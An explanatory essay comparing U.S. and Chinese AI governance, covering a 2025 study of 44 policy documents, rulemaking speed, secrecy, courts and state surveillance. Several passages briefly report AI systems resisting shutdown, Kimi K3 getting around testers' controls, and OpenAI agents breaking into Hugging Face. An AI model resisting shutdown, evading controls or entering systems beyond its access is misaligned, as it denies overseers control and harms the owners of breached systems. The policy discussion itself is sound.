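Differences between legal systems can hide agreement about the dangers of AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents to look for such agreement, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including government policies, technical standards and company papers. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and picked out 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI.

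They then rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" meant most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two researchers rated each subject independently, then discussed any disagreements. They didn't calculate a formal measure of how consistently the team had sorted the passages, so the ratings depend heavily on their judgment.

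| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragile, biased or unexplainable systems; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial tests |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; trial projects |

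The two countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. On governance, they agreed strongly only on the least demanding measures, such as consulting experts, which any government can support. Liability and disclosure requirements, by contrast, place burdens on companies or officials.

China and the United States can also treat the same danger differently. In American documents, the question was how much an AI system would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. In China, CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. TC260's February 2024 requirements mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

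Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar difference over audits. American documents described outside reviewers as desirable in themselves, partly because they may find problems the developer has missed. Chinese documents described them as an option for companies without the staff to test their own models. Although both countries supported outside audits, a Chinese company with enough testing staff could decide it doesn't need one, whereas an American reader would expect an independent auditor.

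The study describes 2024 better than the present, because 161 of its 189 American passages came from documents issued by the federal executive, above all President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. That order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. The biological threshold would have covered specialized tools that California's law leaves out. The study's rating for licensing and registration therefore depends on an American rule that no longer exists.

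The study also predates all three editions of TC260's Framework. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of both risks in the United States. Framework 3.0 contains detailed warnings about both, so a new study would probably find closer agreement. It might also find the White House further from Beijing than before because, according to Uuk, Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax".

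### Can an authoritarian state act faster?

The analyst Lian Jye Su says central authority might help China in an AI disaster, and China's record on rulemaking gives this some support. The CAC took less than seven months to move from a draft rule on companion chatbots to an enforceable one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. Chinese ministries don't need to negotiate with an elected parliament, and companies rarely resist them in public.

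The comparison is a little unfair, because China's companion rule covers only one product, while the EU's AI Act applies to AI in general. China has also been slow to pass a law that broad, and officials are still only promising one. Central authority helps China regulate quickly when its leaders have already decided what they want.

The United States also showed in June that a democracy can act quickly. The Commerce Department could restrict two of the world's most capable models without a new law because Congress had already given the executive broad powers for other purposes. Anthropic had no chance to delay the decision through months of consultation.

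This speed has drawbacks. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which leaves companies unsure what they may do. Stratfor, a risk analysis firm, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors abroad. A developer that can't predict the government's reaction might also show officials less, which would defeat the purpose of a safety review.

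The EU's slower process gave developers time to hire testers and write safety frameworks, because they knew their duties a year before the Commission could fine them. But a small evaluation unit can't examine many models at once, and the Commission has to justify its orders in court, so the process could be too slow for a sudden jump in AI models' abilities.

The early weeks of the Covid-19 epidemic show why a government's ability to act quickly isn't enough. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness. Four days later, police reprimanded him for spreading false rumors. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed between people, and on 23 January they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Few democracies could have done that in three days, but the Chinese authorities had already lost several weeks.

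### Secrecy, courts and the press

Critics of the Chinese system expect the same thing to happen with AI. An engineer in Hangzhou who finds that a model can help make a virus may tell a manager, who may prefer not to alarm officials. If the manager does nothing, the engineer has few safe alternatives, because Chinese newspapers answer to the Party and the government limits what independent groups can do. Without outside pressure, a local official who wants a successful AI company in the city can also ignore the problem.

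Chinese courts offer companies limited help against regulators. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue an agency over a particular decision, such as a fine, but judges can't hear a direct challenge to a ministry's rule. The Party also leads the courts. A developer has a further reason not to sue the CAC if its next product needs the agency's approval.

Defenders can answer that secrecy sometimes helps people admit mistakes. Companies may tell regulators more if they don't expect it to become news, and airlines use confidential reporting for this reason. American states accept this argument. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) treats the frontier safety reports that states receive as confidential and proposes a secure channel for sharing them.

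China's system is also less closed than critics suggest. TC260 has published warnings about deceptive models, Beijing-based Concordia AI reports on risks, and anyone can test the many models that Chinese developers publish. Outsiders can examine an open Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one. Still, TC260 didn't name the models that resisted shutdown, and it was British testers who found Kimi K3 getting around their controls.

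The US government's secrecy could hide abuse as well as danger. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who review models before release could demand changes to the models' outputs. It cites the Chinese government's power to veto AI products as an example of where this could lead. Neither organization shows that officials have used the framework in these ways, but the public couldn't easily tell if they had.

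Secrecy is harder to maintain in the United States, however. Journalists learned what the unpublished framework covers within hours of the White House meetings about it, and several senators wrote to demand more information. Anthropic and the administration are fighting in federal court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". This does not guarantee a good decision, but people outside the government can keep questioning officials until they answer or a judge orders them to.

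Even a strong regulator can learn more about an incident from a company's public disclosure than from its own monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to Yicai. The EU's enforcement powers did not begin until days later, and it has since opened a channel for whistleblowers.

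### The state's own use of AI

A government can also be the source of a long-term danger. Rulers who want to watch a whole population have always needed many informers, censors and police, some of whom may refuse orders or talk to outsiders. AI can do much of their work at low cost. Over several decades, this could make it nearly impossible for citizens to organize against a bad government or even learn that others share their complaints. Keeping AI under human control wouldn't remove this danger, because the rulers would be the people controlling the surveillance system.

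The EU limits such uses in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. It also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. But the exceptions are significant. Police may use live recognition to search for missing people and suspects in serious crimes, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

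American and British AI policies do much less to limit government surveillance. Trump's June order doesn't limit it, and the California and New York frontier laws regulate developers rather than police. In both countries, the limits come mostly from older rights that judges enforce. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of where someone's phone has been. British police still use live facial recognition, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for.

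Chinese plans usually present the state's use of AI as a benefit. In 2017 the State Council wanted AI to detect changes in group psychology early, and the AI Plus opinions promote AI in public security and social governance. TC260's Frameworks deal with faulty systems, criminals, careless companies, foreign pressure and harm to society, but have no category for a government that uses AI against its own people. Officials would probably say that such monitoring protects the public. Cameras do help police find criminals and lost children, but they can also identify everyone at a protest.

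Other Chinese texts do restrict the state. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to government bodies as well as companies. Its Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only if they are needed for public security and marked by clear signs. A CAC and police ministry rule, in force since June 2025, bans facial recognition equipment from private areas such as hotel rooms and public toilets. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but must not decide cases. In 2021 China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

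Siddiqui and colleagues rated agreement on privacy as weak, but they looked mainly at documents about AI and acknowledged that they might have missed common ground in legislation such as the 2021 law. China's AI plans and risk frameworks therefore largely leave out the state's own use of AI, but its law as a whole does not. The legal limits on the state are weakest where citizens would most need them. "Public security" is the main justification for cameras in public places, the police have a large say in what it requires, and no independent court can easily overrule them. The UNESCO recommendation isn't binding on any country.
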